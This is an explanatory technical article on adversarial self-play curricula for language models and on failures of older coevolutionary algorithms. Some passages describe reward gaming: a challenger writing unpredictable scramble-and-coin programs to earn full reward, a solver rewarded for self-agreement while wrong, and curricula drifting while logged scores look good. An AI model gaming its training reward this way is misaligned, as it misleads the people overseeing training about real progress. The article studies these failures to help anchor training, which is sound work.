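# Why adversarial self-play curricula for language models drift, and how to anchor them

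## How challenger-solver training works, and the case for running it without outside data

Challenger-solver self-play trains a language model on tasks that a language model wrote. The challenger, which papers also call a proposer, generator or conjecturer, writes a task, and the solver attempts it. The goal is to improve the solver. The roles can be two models or one model under different prompts. Because the challenger changes along with the solver, the loop produces its own curriculum. In the purest version, no tasks or answers come from outside.

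The idea gained ground in 2025, when two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, made clear gains on reasoning tests without any human-written training tasks. Results since then have been mixed, and many such loops improve for a while and then stall, get worse, or keep producing hard tasks that no longer matter to the people running them. Researchers disagree about why, and the disagreement depends on details of how the loop works.

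### Reinforcement learning and the group average

A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can give many different answers to one question. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several answers, gives each a number called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model this way, basing rewards on the final answer and leaving the reasoning unconstrained. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

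They used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group. The trainer samples $G$ attempts at the same task, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

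Take eight attempts at one task, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong attempt gets −1. If none is correct, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to push up or down. The same happens if all eight are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this holds as an exact rule. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the update for that task is

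$$g = \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction of change that makes the correct attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The multiplier $\sigma$ is just the standard deviation of the rewards. For eight attempts it works out like this:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Multiplier $\sigma$ |
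| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Unanimous groups are common in practice. A solver that gets a task right 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and it learns nothing from those eight answers. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. A challenger could reduce this wasted computation by writing tasks to fit the current solver instead of drawing them from a fixed list.

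The pass rate is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that are correct. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a 50% pass rate is the most informative by four different measures. One of them counts the pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt within a group. A group of eight attempts has 16 such pairs when four succeed, but only 7 when one does. A task can split the solver's attempts evenly and still not be worth learning, and the paper offers 50% as a target for signal strength, not as the best curriculum overall.

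### One turn of the loop

With a challenger added, a training step has more parts. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a version built on small Python programs, which goes as follows:

1. The challenger writes a program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program on that input and records the output, which becomes the correct answer.
3. A filter called the data gate admits the task to the training pool or rejects it.
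4. The solver sees the program and the input, and makes 16 attempts to predict the output. The trainer scores each attempt.
5. The trainer updates both roles with GRPO. The solver earns reward for its answers, and the challenger earns one minus the solver's pass rate on its task.

In the last step, the two roles compete. As the solver improves, the challenger stops getting rewarded for old kinds of task and can increase its reward only by writing harder ones. Most systems give no reward for impossible tasks, since otherwise the challenger's best strategy would be to write gibberish. Little in the scheme is specific to code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same loop to agents that answer questions by searching for information, with the search environment in place of the Python interpreter.

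### A verifier's reward and a self-consistency reward

The interpreter in that example is a verifier, a check outside the model that decides whether an answer is correct. Test suites and proof checkers are also verifiers. Many subjects have no verifier, so some loops use a self-consistency reward instead. This scores an answer by its agreement with the solver's other answers to the same task, without using the true answer.

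Suppose the challenger asks for the average speed of a car that drives up a hill at 30 km/h and back down the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends twice as long going up as coming down, but 45 is a tempting answer. Suppose also that the solver answers 45 in five of eight attempts and 40 in the other three.

When a verifier gives the three correct attempts a reward of 1, GRPO's normalization gives each 40 an advantage of +1.29 and each 45 an advantage of −0.77. If the reward is instead based on agreement with the most common answer, each 45 gets +0.77 and each 40 gets −1.29. The signs are reversed but the magnitudes are the same, so the update pushes the solver just as hard in the wrong direction. Nothing inside the loop reveals the error, since the recorded pass rate is five in eight, which looks like a task of suitable difficulty.

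Two variations on the vote don't solve the problem. Pu and colleagues used a graded reward equal to the share of attempts that agree, so in this example 45 would receive a reward of 5/8 and 40 a reward of 3/8. And "majority" usually means only the largest group of matching answers, as *TRUER* (2026) explains, so three attempts at 45 could outvote two at 40 if the other three all differed.

Repeated updates compound the error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of where this can lead. A small model, trained by majority vote on science questions, correctly worked out in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It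 also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

Voting can still work, because the most common answer is usually right on tasks within a model's reach. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats the question of when votes can replace verification as unsettled, but suggests that it depends on whether voting errors across a batch of tasks have a component in common. On that view, a wrong vote on one task does little harm if the wrong votes on other tasks push training in unrelated directions. The broader record favours verifiers, though. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available signals from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and demonstrated self-improvement follows that ranking.

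### The case for zero data

Guo and colleagues ended their paper by arguing that the key to unlocking reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Taken at face value, this is close to an argument for self-play. A trainer can buy computing power, and a code interpreter is already a good verifier for programs, so the remaining need is a supply of hard questions.

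People are a slow and expensive source of training tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that building large expert-made collections may soon become unsustainable, and that a system more capable than humans might have little left to learn from tasks that humans can set. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same shortage, noting that developers are exhausting most sources of high-quality data. A fixed collection also becomes less useful as the solver improves, because GRPO gets no training signal from a task once the solver answers it correctly on every attempt.

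Board games made it believable that a system could learn without human examples. *LongZero* (2026) traces the line of work back to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go from its rules alone and became stronger than the earlier program that had beaten the best human players. Because it played against itself, it always had an opponent of its own strength, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AlphaGo Zero played only Go, the game its makers wanted it to be good at, whereas a challenger chooses its own questions and nobody has fixed in advance what they should be about.

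#### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues trained one model in both roles, with Python as the verifier. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out whichever is missing. It predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples. The loop began from a single program that returns its input unchanged. New tasks had to run without error, avoid a list of unsafe packages, and give the same result twice. They updated the model with a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average for its role and type of task, whereas GRPO uses the average for the individual question.

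Their best-known result concerns Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for code. Its overall score, an average across programming and mathematics benchmarks, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Programming rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1. The mathematics gain is surprising because the training consisted entirely of small programs. The best comparison model reached 48.6 overall, and all the comparison models were trained by reinforcement learning on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated examples.

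That lead depends on averaging the two subjects. On mathematics alone, several models trained on curated mathematics data scored higher, with the best at 45.8. The gains also varied with the starting model. Among the code-specialised models, they grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated data.

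#### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and used no verifier. They made two copies of one base model and trained them in turns. First they froze the solver and trained the challenger with GRPO to write mathematics problems, rewarding it most when about half of the solver's answers agreed. Then they froze the challenger, had it write 8,000 problems, and sampled ten answers to each from the solver. They kept a problem if three to seven of the ten matched the most common answer, and trained the solver using that answer as the label. In the main experiment, they repeated this process for three rounds.

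They also ran a useful control, in which the solver trained on problems from a challenger that had received no training of its own. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | With untrained challenger | With trained challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
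| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

All four models improved. On three of them, training the challenger accounts for two-thirds of the gain or more. On Qwen3-8B it accounts for about a third, and the rest came from practising on self-written problems at all. Scores on general reasoning tests rose too, from 26.34 to 31.15 for Qwen3-4B. (The abstract gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points for that model, and so does the version that Huang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The tables imply 7.36 and 4.81.)

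The comparison with human data is probably the strongest single argument for training without outside data. Qwen3-4B trained on human-labelled problems averages 50.6 across the same seven benchmarks, against 49.9 for R-Zero. R-Zero's problems also got harder over training, as intended. A solver saved after the first round scored 59% on that round's problems and 47% on those from the third. But the labels, which are the solver's majority answers, became less accurate. Checked against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third.

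"Zero data" means only that the two systems receive no outside tasks or answers during self-play. Both start from models already trained on a great deal of human text, and people made choices that steer the tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose three types of programming puzzle, and the R-Zero prompt specifies a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

### Plateau, collapse and drift

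Reports of trouble in these loops use a loose vocabulary, and three different outcomes are worth keeping apart.

In a plateau, real improvement stops at a level above the starting point. In the stable runs by Pu and colleagues, the solver's accuracy at predicting program outputs rose from about 0.14 to about 0.7. Most of the rise came in the first 160 steps, while the challenger was still contributing new problems. The solver then improved more slowly by reusing stored problems, and stopped improving around step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the challenger's outputs still qualified for training.

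Collapse means that real performance falls to its starting level or below, or that the tasks narrow to a few degenerate forms. When the same researchers switched off the data gate and rewarded the solver for self-consistency, its accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. Its reward rose almost to the maximum because its attempts agreed with one another, even though nearly all of them were wrong. Researchers often use the word more loosely. Huang and colleagues call R-Zero's decline after its third round a collapse, but the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.12 to 46.52 on mathematics, still above its starting score of 42.57. The decline came sooner in smaller models, and the smallest peaked after one round.

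Drift is harder to see, because the generated tasks move away from the ones the trainer cares about while the loop's own scores stay good. For example, a company might want a model to repair faulty software, but its challenger might learn to generate long chains of arithmetic, written as programs, that the solver gets right about half the time. The verifier can check every answer and the pass rate stays near 50%, but the solver becomes excellent at arithmetic without getting better at repairing software. Yu and colleagues describe a milder form as a general tendency, in which a challenger left to itself generates mostly clean, familiar tasks close to what its base model saw most often, and too few rare and demanding ones. They also warn that this narrowing does not show up immediately in benchmark scores, though they support this more with argument than with measurement.

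An anchor is anything from outside the loop that constrains which tasks the challenger generates, which ones enter training or which ones earn reward. The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero is an anchor, and the sentence about high-school students in the R-Zero prompt is a weaker one. The dispute is over which anchors a loop needs, and that depends on what goes wrong without them. The loop may have no defined goal, so that beating the current challenger need not be progress at anything. The solver may forget old abilities that current tasks no longer exercise. The challenger's reward may set the difficulty badly. Unchecked tasks with ambiguous or wrong answers may contaminate the training pool. The challenger may run out of new problems and reword the same few. Or its tasks may be valid, new and suitably hard, but no longer relevant to anything the trainer wanted.

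## How coevolutionary algorithms failed before language models

The idea of training a system against tests that adapt to it predates language models. From 1990 onwards, researchers in evolutionary computing, who improve designs and programs through simulated natural selection, built such training loops. They spent much of the next fifteen years working out why so many gave disappointing results.

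An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate solution in a population with a fixed formula, discards the worst, and refills the population with altered copies and mixtures of the best. A coevolutionary algorithm instead scores each candidate by its results against other candidates or tests, which are also evolving. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, describes this as a method for problems with no available function for evaluating solutions. Researchers use "learner" for what is being improved and "test" or "evaluator" for what measures it. In a challenger-solver loop, the solver corresponds to the learner and each generated task to a test.

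### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions such as "compare items 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". The list has to sort any input, and shorter lists are better. For 16 items, the best known network in 1962 had 65 of these exchanges, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. Others found networks with 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green found one with 60. That was still the record when Hillis tried to evolve a short network by computer, as described in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990).

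Hillis first tried ordinary evolution on a population of 65,536 sorting networks. For up to 5,000 generations, the computer scored each network on a random sample of lists and bred the better half. The best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 design. One cause was that the population settled on a reasonable design that no small change could improve. The other was that the tests became too easy. After a few generations almost every viable network could sort most of the lists, so the scores barely distinguished one network from another. This wasted computation in much the same way as a GRPO group whose answers all get the same reward.

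He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. Networks and parasites lived on a grid, and each network was tested against the parasite at its location. The network scored for the lists it sorted, and the parasite scored for the lists the network got wrong. When many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it multiplied, and networks with the flaw scored worse. Testing also took less computation, because a few well-aimed lists could replace many random ones. Runs with fixed scoring got stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no tendency to get stuck after tens of thousands. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

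This is a good result, but not all of it came from coevolution. Hillis started every network with 32 exchanges that most of the best human designs shared, which is more than half of the final 61. He also tried changing the test lists over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the evolved version in detail, so the paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tests adapting rather than merely changing.

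The problem was also unusually safe. A network that sorts every list of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any list of 16 items, so the only tests needed were the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such lists, all valid and relevant. The parasites could not evolve a test with a wrong answer or one on the wrong subject, but a language model in the challenger's role can produce both.

Coevolution soon spread to games, simulated robots and scheduling. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis that catalogues the results, reports that coevolution did very well at backgammon, possibly because the game's dice and reversibility suit it, and less well at other games. The thesis also catalogues the failures and traces them to scoring candidates relative to each other. This literature predates language models, so the parallels drawn here with challenger-solver loops are inferences from shared mechanisms.

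### Disengagement

Tests are informative only while learners score differently on them. In disengagement, one side wins every contest, so all the learners within each population get the same score and selection can't favor any of them. Miconi and Channon describe a case in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, from when they first tried a simple two-population method on simulated creatures that compete for a box. One population found a fairly effective technique, which spread until every member beat every opponent. Because the opponents all lost every contest, they then evolved at random.

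Cartlidge explains that the process reinforces itself. Suppose that eight out of ten tests defeat every learner, and the other two defeat only some. Only those two show which learners are better, but they score lowest because they sometimes lose. They therefore leave fewer offspring, and the next generation contains even fewer tests that distinguish between learners.

Success can cause disengagement too. Once every network sorts every list, all the test lists score zero and selection no longer favours the difficult ones. The lists drift towards easier ones, and the networks can then get worse without penalty.

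A challenger-solver loop disengages when the solver's attempts at each task in the curriculum all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. A challenger that earns more for harder tasks will move towards ones the solver always fails, unless the trainer rules them out. If all its tasks are this hard, the challenger's own rewards are also identical and it stops learning too. The damage would probably be milder than in evolution, because a disengaged population keeps mutating and loses abilities at random, while a model that receives no updates mostly stays the same.

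Cartlidge's remedy, called reduced virulence, holds back the reward for tests that win too often. Miconi and Channon instead set two members of one population against the same opponent and compared their scores on a continuous scale, so that a narrow defeat counted for more than a heavy one. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, but it lacks a continuous scale when the verifier only returns right or wrong. Partial credit for the share of a test suite that a program passes would provide one, and could keep a solver learning from tasks it never fully solves.

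### Mediocre stable states

Two populations can also settle into an arrangement that gives both acceptable scores and improves neither. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called this a "mediocre stable state" in their 1998 paper *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, and the name stuck. The usual explanation is collusion. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players who take turns playing white. If every player deliberately loses as black, they all win half their games, as they would by playing well against equals.

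It isn't obvious what would keep the chess players there, because a player who started trying as black would win more than half the time, and selection would favour that player. Cartlidge's other example is more convincing. One population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. The ideal generator is random, and the ideal predictor guesses heads and tails equally often. Suppose half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. Against a random generator, each is right half the time, which is also the ideal predictor's score. The scores therefore don't show that every predictor is brittle, even though a generator that produced only heads would defeat half of them completely.

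A challenger whose reward is highest when the solver's pass rate is near 50% could reach a similar state. It might write programs that scramble a number thoroughly and return 0 or 1 depending on the result. The interpreter computes the right answer every time, so the task is valid. The solver cannot work out the result without running the program, so it guesses and is right about half the time. The challenger would receive its full reward and the tasks would appear in the logs as verified and ideally difficult, even though the solver's rewards push it in no consistent direction.

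Self-consistency rewards allow another kind of collusion, among a single solver's attempts. The collapse that Pu and colleagues recorded took this form, so this kind of collusion is more than a conjecture.

As of 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically to prevent mediocre stability. But Ficici and Pollack proposed a setup with three populations that bears on the coin example. A test earned reward for being both hard for a hostile learner and easy for a friendly one. A random coin and the scrambling program would both do badly under this rule, because the friendly learner can't predict them either. In Cartlidge's view, the difficulty is that a third population adds complexity and the setup assumes a test can be competitive and cooperative at once.

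### Cycling and the numbers game

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can switch to the winning move in every round and be back at the start after three. Coevolving populations can cycle in the same way over many generations. One cause is intransitivity, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The other is forgetting, because selection rewards a learner only for beating its current opponents, and an ability that none of them tests can disappear. When the old opponents return, the learner has to acquire it again. Cartlidge cites a natural example from a field study of side-blotched lizards, in which three male mating strategies, each able to displace one of the others, rose and fell over six years.

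Cycles are hard to diagnose in complicated problems, where nobody knows a candidate's true quality. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore invented the numbers game, in which each individual is a list of numbers representing skills, and higher numbers are better. The algorithm uses only the results of contests, but the experimenter can also see the numbers and so compare apparent progress with real progress.

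In the intransitive version, two individuals compete on whichever skill they are closest in. Take three individuals with two skills each:

- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because they are closer in the second skill and 1 is more than 0.
- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because they are closer in the second skill and 2 is more than 1.
- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because they are closer in the first skill and 0 is more than −1.

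A population that moved from (0, 0) to (2, 1), then to (−1, 2), and then back to (0, 0) would have won at every step but made no overall progress.

A search doesn't necessarily get caught in such cycles. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest algorithm, which keeps one individual, mutates it at random and adopts the mutant if it wins. They proved that this algorithm makes steady progress in the intransitive numbers game. Half of the winning mutations lower one of the two skills, but the average winning mutation raises both. The search wanders aimlessly only if the winning directions cancel out exactly, which is a very special case. A larger population doesn't help in that case.

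In a challenger-solver loop, forgetting seems the more likely cause of cycling. A challenger might concentrate on geometry until the solver masters it, then move to probability. If the solver then gets worse at geometry, geometry problems become rewarding again and the challenger returns to them. The solver would appear to be learning in each phase. Coevolutionary algorithms usually guard against this by keeping an archive of past opponents that new candidates must also beat.

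### Over-specialisation

Over-specialisation can occur without circular relations. Cartlidge imagines two populations of tennis players, one of which has slow reactions. The other learns to exploit this by hitting harder. Both populations then compete to hit ever harder, and neglect accuracy, agility and stamina. They keep getting better at beating each other but would lose easily to a good all-round player.

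A version of the numbers game called compare-on-one shows how this works. It comes from de Jong and Pollack (2003), in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*. A learner $a$ meets an evaluator $e$, and the contest depends only on the evaluator's highest skill:

$$m = \arg\max_i e_i, \qquad a \text{ wins if and only if } a_m \ge e_m$$

Against the evaluator (7, 1), only the first skill matters. A learner at (5, 5) loses, because 5 is less than 7. If it moves to (8, 2) it starts to win, even though its second skill has dropped from 5 to 2. Whether anyone notices the loss depends on which evaluators are present:

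| Learner | Against (7, 1) | Against (8, 0) | Against (1, 4) | Weakest skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5) | loses | loses | wins | 5 |
| (8, 2) | wins | wins | loses | 2 |

If the population contains an evaluator like (1, 4), the results show that the new learner has lost some of the second skill. If it contains only evaluators like (7, 1) and (8, 0), the new learner looks better in every respect. The evaluators can then respond with (9, 1) and the learner with (10, 0), and both sides keep improving at the first skill while the second falls to zero.

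De Jong and Pollack tested how well different algorithms avoid this. In their hardest version, each individual had five skills, and every mutation changed two of them by random amounts between −0.15 and +0.05. As a result, 86% of the mutations that raised one skill lowered another. A method succeeded if it raised the learner's weakest skill. Most methods failed, neglecting at least one skill and sometimes getting worse overall. The methods that kept improving rewarded an evaluator for telling learners apart, and replaced it only with an offspring that made all the same distinctions and at least one more. In an easier version with two skills, where one evaluator could test both and mutations had no downward bias, every method made some progress.

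Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, asked whether focusing (over-specialisation) or intransitivity (rock-paper-scissors relations between candidates) deserves more attention. They proved that a large class of coevolution problems can be represented as a numbers game, in which each candidate is a point in space and the candidate with greater coordinates wins. Results from the game therefore apply more widely than they seem to. They then tested a simple algorithm for countering focusing on the numbers game. Unexpectedly, focusing in transitive games could cause more trouble than intransitivity did. They advised practitioners to be at least as wary of focusing as of intransitivity.

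Whether focusing harms the learner depends on the algorithm and on how skills interact. Funes and Pujals prove that their simple search also makes progress on a form of the focusing game, but their mutations have no downward bias. Mutations in de Jong and Pollack's hard version do. Suppose that every evaluator in that version tests the first skill, and selection keeps only mutations that raise it. On average, each accepted mutation then adds 0.025 to the first skill and subtracts 0.05 from one other skill. The learner's score keeps rising even though it loses twice as much skill as it gains.

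So for language models, much depends on whether practice at one thing damages another. Absolute Zero is somewhat reassuring, since practice on programs also improved the model's mathematics. But the two subjects are closely related, so the result is little evidence about whether a loop devoted to programming puzzles would preserve, for instance, a model's tact or caution.

This is the old failure that looks most like drift. A challenger that writes ever longer arithmetic problems when the trainer wanted software repairs is behaving much like the tennis players who kept hitting harder. Its training loop would contain no task that showed what had happened to other skills.

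### The missing yardstick

All of these failures are harder to catch because the opponents in a coevolutionary run change, so scores from different generations aren't comparable. In a numbers game with a single skill, for example, a learner wins if its number is at least as high as the test's. A learner at 5 wins half its contests against tests numbered 1 to 10, as does a learner at 50 against tests from 1 to 100 and a learner at 2 against tests from 1 to 4. The score can therefore stay at 50% while the learner improves from 5 to 50 or declines from 5 to 2.

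In biology, the Red Queen effect means that a species must keep adapting just to hold its own against others that are adapting too. It is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In computing, the term has a more worrying meaning, which is that a population keeps adapting without making progress. Funes and Pujals formally define a run as having the Red Queen property if some early generation keeps beating later ones indefinitely.

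As Cartlidge points out, this makes the usual graph of fitness over time almost useless. A rise can mean that one population improved, its opponents got worse, or both declined at different rates. The same ambiguity affects a solver's pass rate on its challenger's tasks, and the challenger's reward. R-Zero's designers, for example, wanted the challenger to keep the solver near an even split. To the extent that it did, the solver's score would stay near the middle whether or not the solver was learning.

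Hillis escaped the problem because he could run a network on every possible list. Researchers who train language models can use outside benchmarks as a partial substitute, and Huang and colleagues used them to find that R-Zero declined after its third round. But as Cartlidge warned about fixed test sets, benchmarks measure progress only while they can still separate good candidates from better ones, and designing one that does so may be as hard as the original problem. Benchmarks also cover only the skills their designers thought to include.

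Without a fixed test, researchers can still compare a candidate with its predecessors, and later researchers developed plots to do this. But Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress that are easy to confuse in such comparisons. Progress is local if new individuals do better than their immediate predecessors against current opponents, historical if they do better against past opponents, and global if they do better against everything in the search space. Selection produces local progress and an archive can encourage historical progress, but neither guarantees global progress, which people who use coevolution to solve problems usually want. Miconi and Channon also repeat Ficici's complaint that early researchers in the field expected their populations to become "better" but seldom defined the word.

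## The view that the loop has no defined goal

Ficici, de Jong and others developed that complaint into a theory. They hold that nobody can tell whether a coevolutionary system is progressing until someone chooses a solution concept, a rule for deciding which candidates count as solutions given the results of all possible interactions. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong puts this choice before any discussion of progress. Yo and de Jong (2007) think the design of a coevolutionary system should start from it, as they write in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*.

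On this view, many of the old failures came from a mismatch between the goal people intended and the one their scoring rewarded. Service (2008) sets out the main solution concepts in the thesis *Co-optimization* and relays the suggestion that familiar pathologies arise when an algorithm implements the wrong one. Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons similarly argue that researchers studying double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, often used coevolution to look for the "best" trading strategy with algorithms that embodied no appropriate idea of what would make a strategy best.

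### Four meanings of "best"

Suppose a trainer has four solvers and cares about two kinds of task. These are their pass rates, in per cent:

| Solver | Arithmetic | Software repair | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| D | 30 | 35 | 32.5 | 30 |

The solution is A if solvers are judged by their average score (maximum expected utility), and B, which never scores below 40, if they are judged by their worst score (maximin).

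A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose one player chooses the solver and the other chooses the kind of task, hoping that the solver fails. No single solver is stable, because the opponent would set repair tasks against A, making C the better choice, and would then switch to arithmetic against C. In equilibrium, the first player chooses A half the time and C half the time, which gives an average of 50 on either kind of task, while the opponent sets arithmetic three times in seven and repair the other four. The first player never chooses B, because it would score only 40. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium also gives the best worst case once mixtures are allowed, which is why its score of 50 is higher than B's 40.

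One solver dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal set contains every solver that no other solver dominates. B dominates D, and no other pair has a dominant solver, so the set is A, B and C.

The same results therefore support four different answers. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of them were repairs, C would have the highest average, 66 to A's 34. The Pareto-optimal set needs no weights, but it leaves the trainer with three solvers and no way to choose among them. De Jong finds the Nash equilibrium attractive because it can involve far fewer learners than the Pareto-optimal set. But a problem can have many equilibria, and some are worse than others for everyone concerned with the learner's score. Hillis's sorting problem didn't require this choice, because a network that sorts every list is best under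 all four rules.

### Whether the reported best keeps improving

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, imagined an algorithm that remembers every candidate and test it has found and reports its best solution from time to time. Ficici showed that whether those solutions keep getting better depends on the solution concept, and that the one implemented by the conventional coevolutionary algorithm doesn't guarantee improvement.

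The trouble is easy to reproduce with an average. Suppose that solvers A and C keep the pass rates in the table on every task of each kind, and that the search gradually finds more tasks:

| Tasks found so far | A's average | C's average | Reported best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 arithmetic, 1 repair | 55 | 45 | A |
| 1 arithmetic, 2 repair | 43.3 | 56.7 | C |
| 3 arithmetic, 2 repair | 62 | 38 | A |

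The algorithm has gone back to a solver it had rejected, even though it has lost no information and neither solver has changed. Under Ficici's preference relation, as restated by Service, solution X is preferable to Y if every collection of candidates and tests that makes Y a solution is contained in a larger collection that makes X one. This can't be true in both directions, so the moves from A to C and from C back to A can't both be improvements.

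The Nash equilibrium does not change in this example, because the half-and-half mixture of A and C averages 50 on every task, however many copies of each kind appear. Archives such as the Nash memory and the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive guarantee steady progress towards a chosen solution concept. But Yo and de Jong point out that these guarantees do not bound the time required, which may be infeasibly long.

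### A small set of tests can be enough

In *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning*, Ficici and Pollack (2001) proposed treating each opponent as a separate objective, an approach known as Pareto coevolution. This preserves information that an average discards. When results are averaged, good and bad ones can cancel out, so two candidates with very different abilities may get the same score (Liskowski and Krawiec, *Discovery of Implicit Objectives by Compression of Interaction Matrix in Test-Based Problems*).

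De Jong and Pollack proved that a small set of tests is enough, provided it is the right one. This answers the objection that there are far too many possible tests. Jaśkowski and Krawiec's *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* gives the example of chess, where every strategy an opponent could use is a test.

They assume that each learner $a$ has hidden levels of several underlying skills, $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and that the algorithm sees only $G(a,e)$, the result of learner $a$ on test $e$. The results must satisfy what they call the interaction requirement. For any two learners $a$ and $b$,

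$$\exists i:\ a_i > b_i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \exists e:\ G(a,e) > G(b,e)$$

From left to right, this means that if $a$ is ahead of $b$ in any skill, it does better than $b$ on some possible test. From right to left, it means that $a$ does better than $b$ on a test only if it is ahead in some skill.

A test "distinguishes" $a$ from $b$ if $a$ gets a better result on it. A complete evaluation set makes every distinction between the current learners that any possible test could make. The theorem is that one learner then dominates another on the tests exactly when it also does so on the underlying skills.

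To prove this, suppose $a$ dominates $b$ on the tests but $b$ is ahead in some skill. By the interaction requirement, $b$ must do better than $a$ on some possible test, so a complete set must contain a test on which $b$ also does better. But $a$ does at least as well as $b$ on every test in the set, which is a contradiction. So $a$ is at least level with $b$ in every skill, and because $a$ wins at least one test, it must be ahead in at least one skill. The argument in the other direction works the same way.

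The set can also be small. With $n$ learners there are fewer than $n^2$ ordered pairs to distinguish, and each needs at most one test. De Jong and Pollack illustrate this with three learners and three tests, where 1 is a success:

| Learner | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distinctions are as follows, with the tests that make them:

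| | better than L1 | better than L2 | better than L3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | – | E2 | none |
| L2 | E3 | – | E3 |
| L3 | E1 | E1, E2 | – |

L3 dominates L1, and L2 is not comparable with either. An average would give L1 and L2 the same score because each has one success, although L2 is the only learner that can pass E3 and L1 can do nothing that L3 can't.

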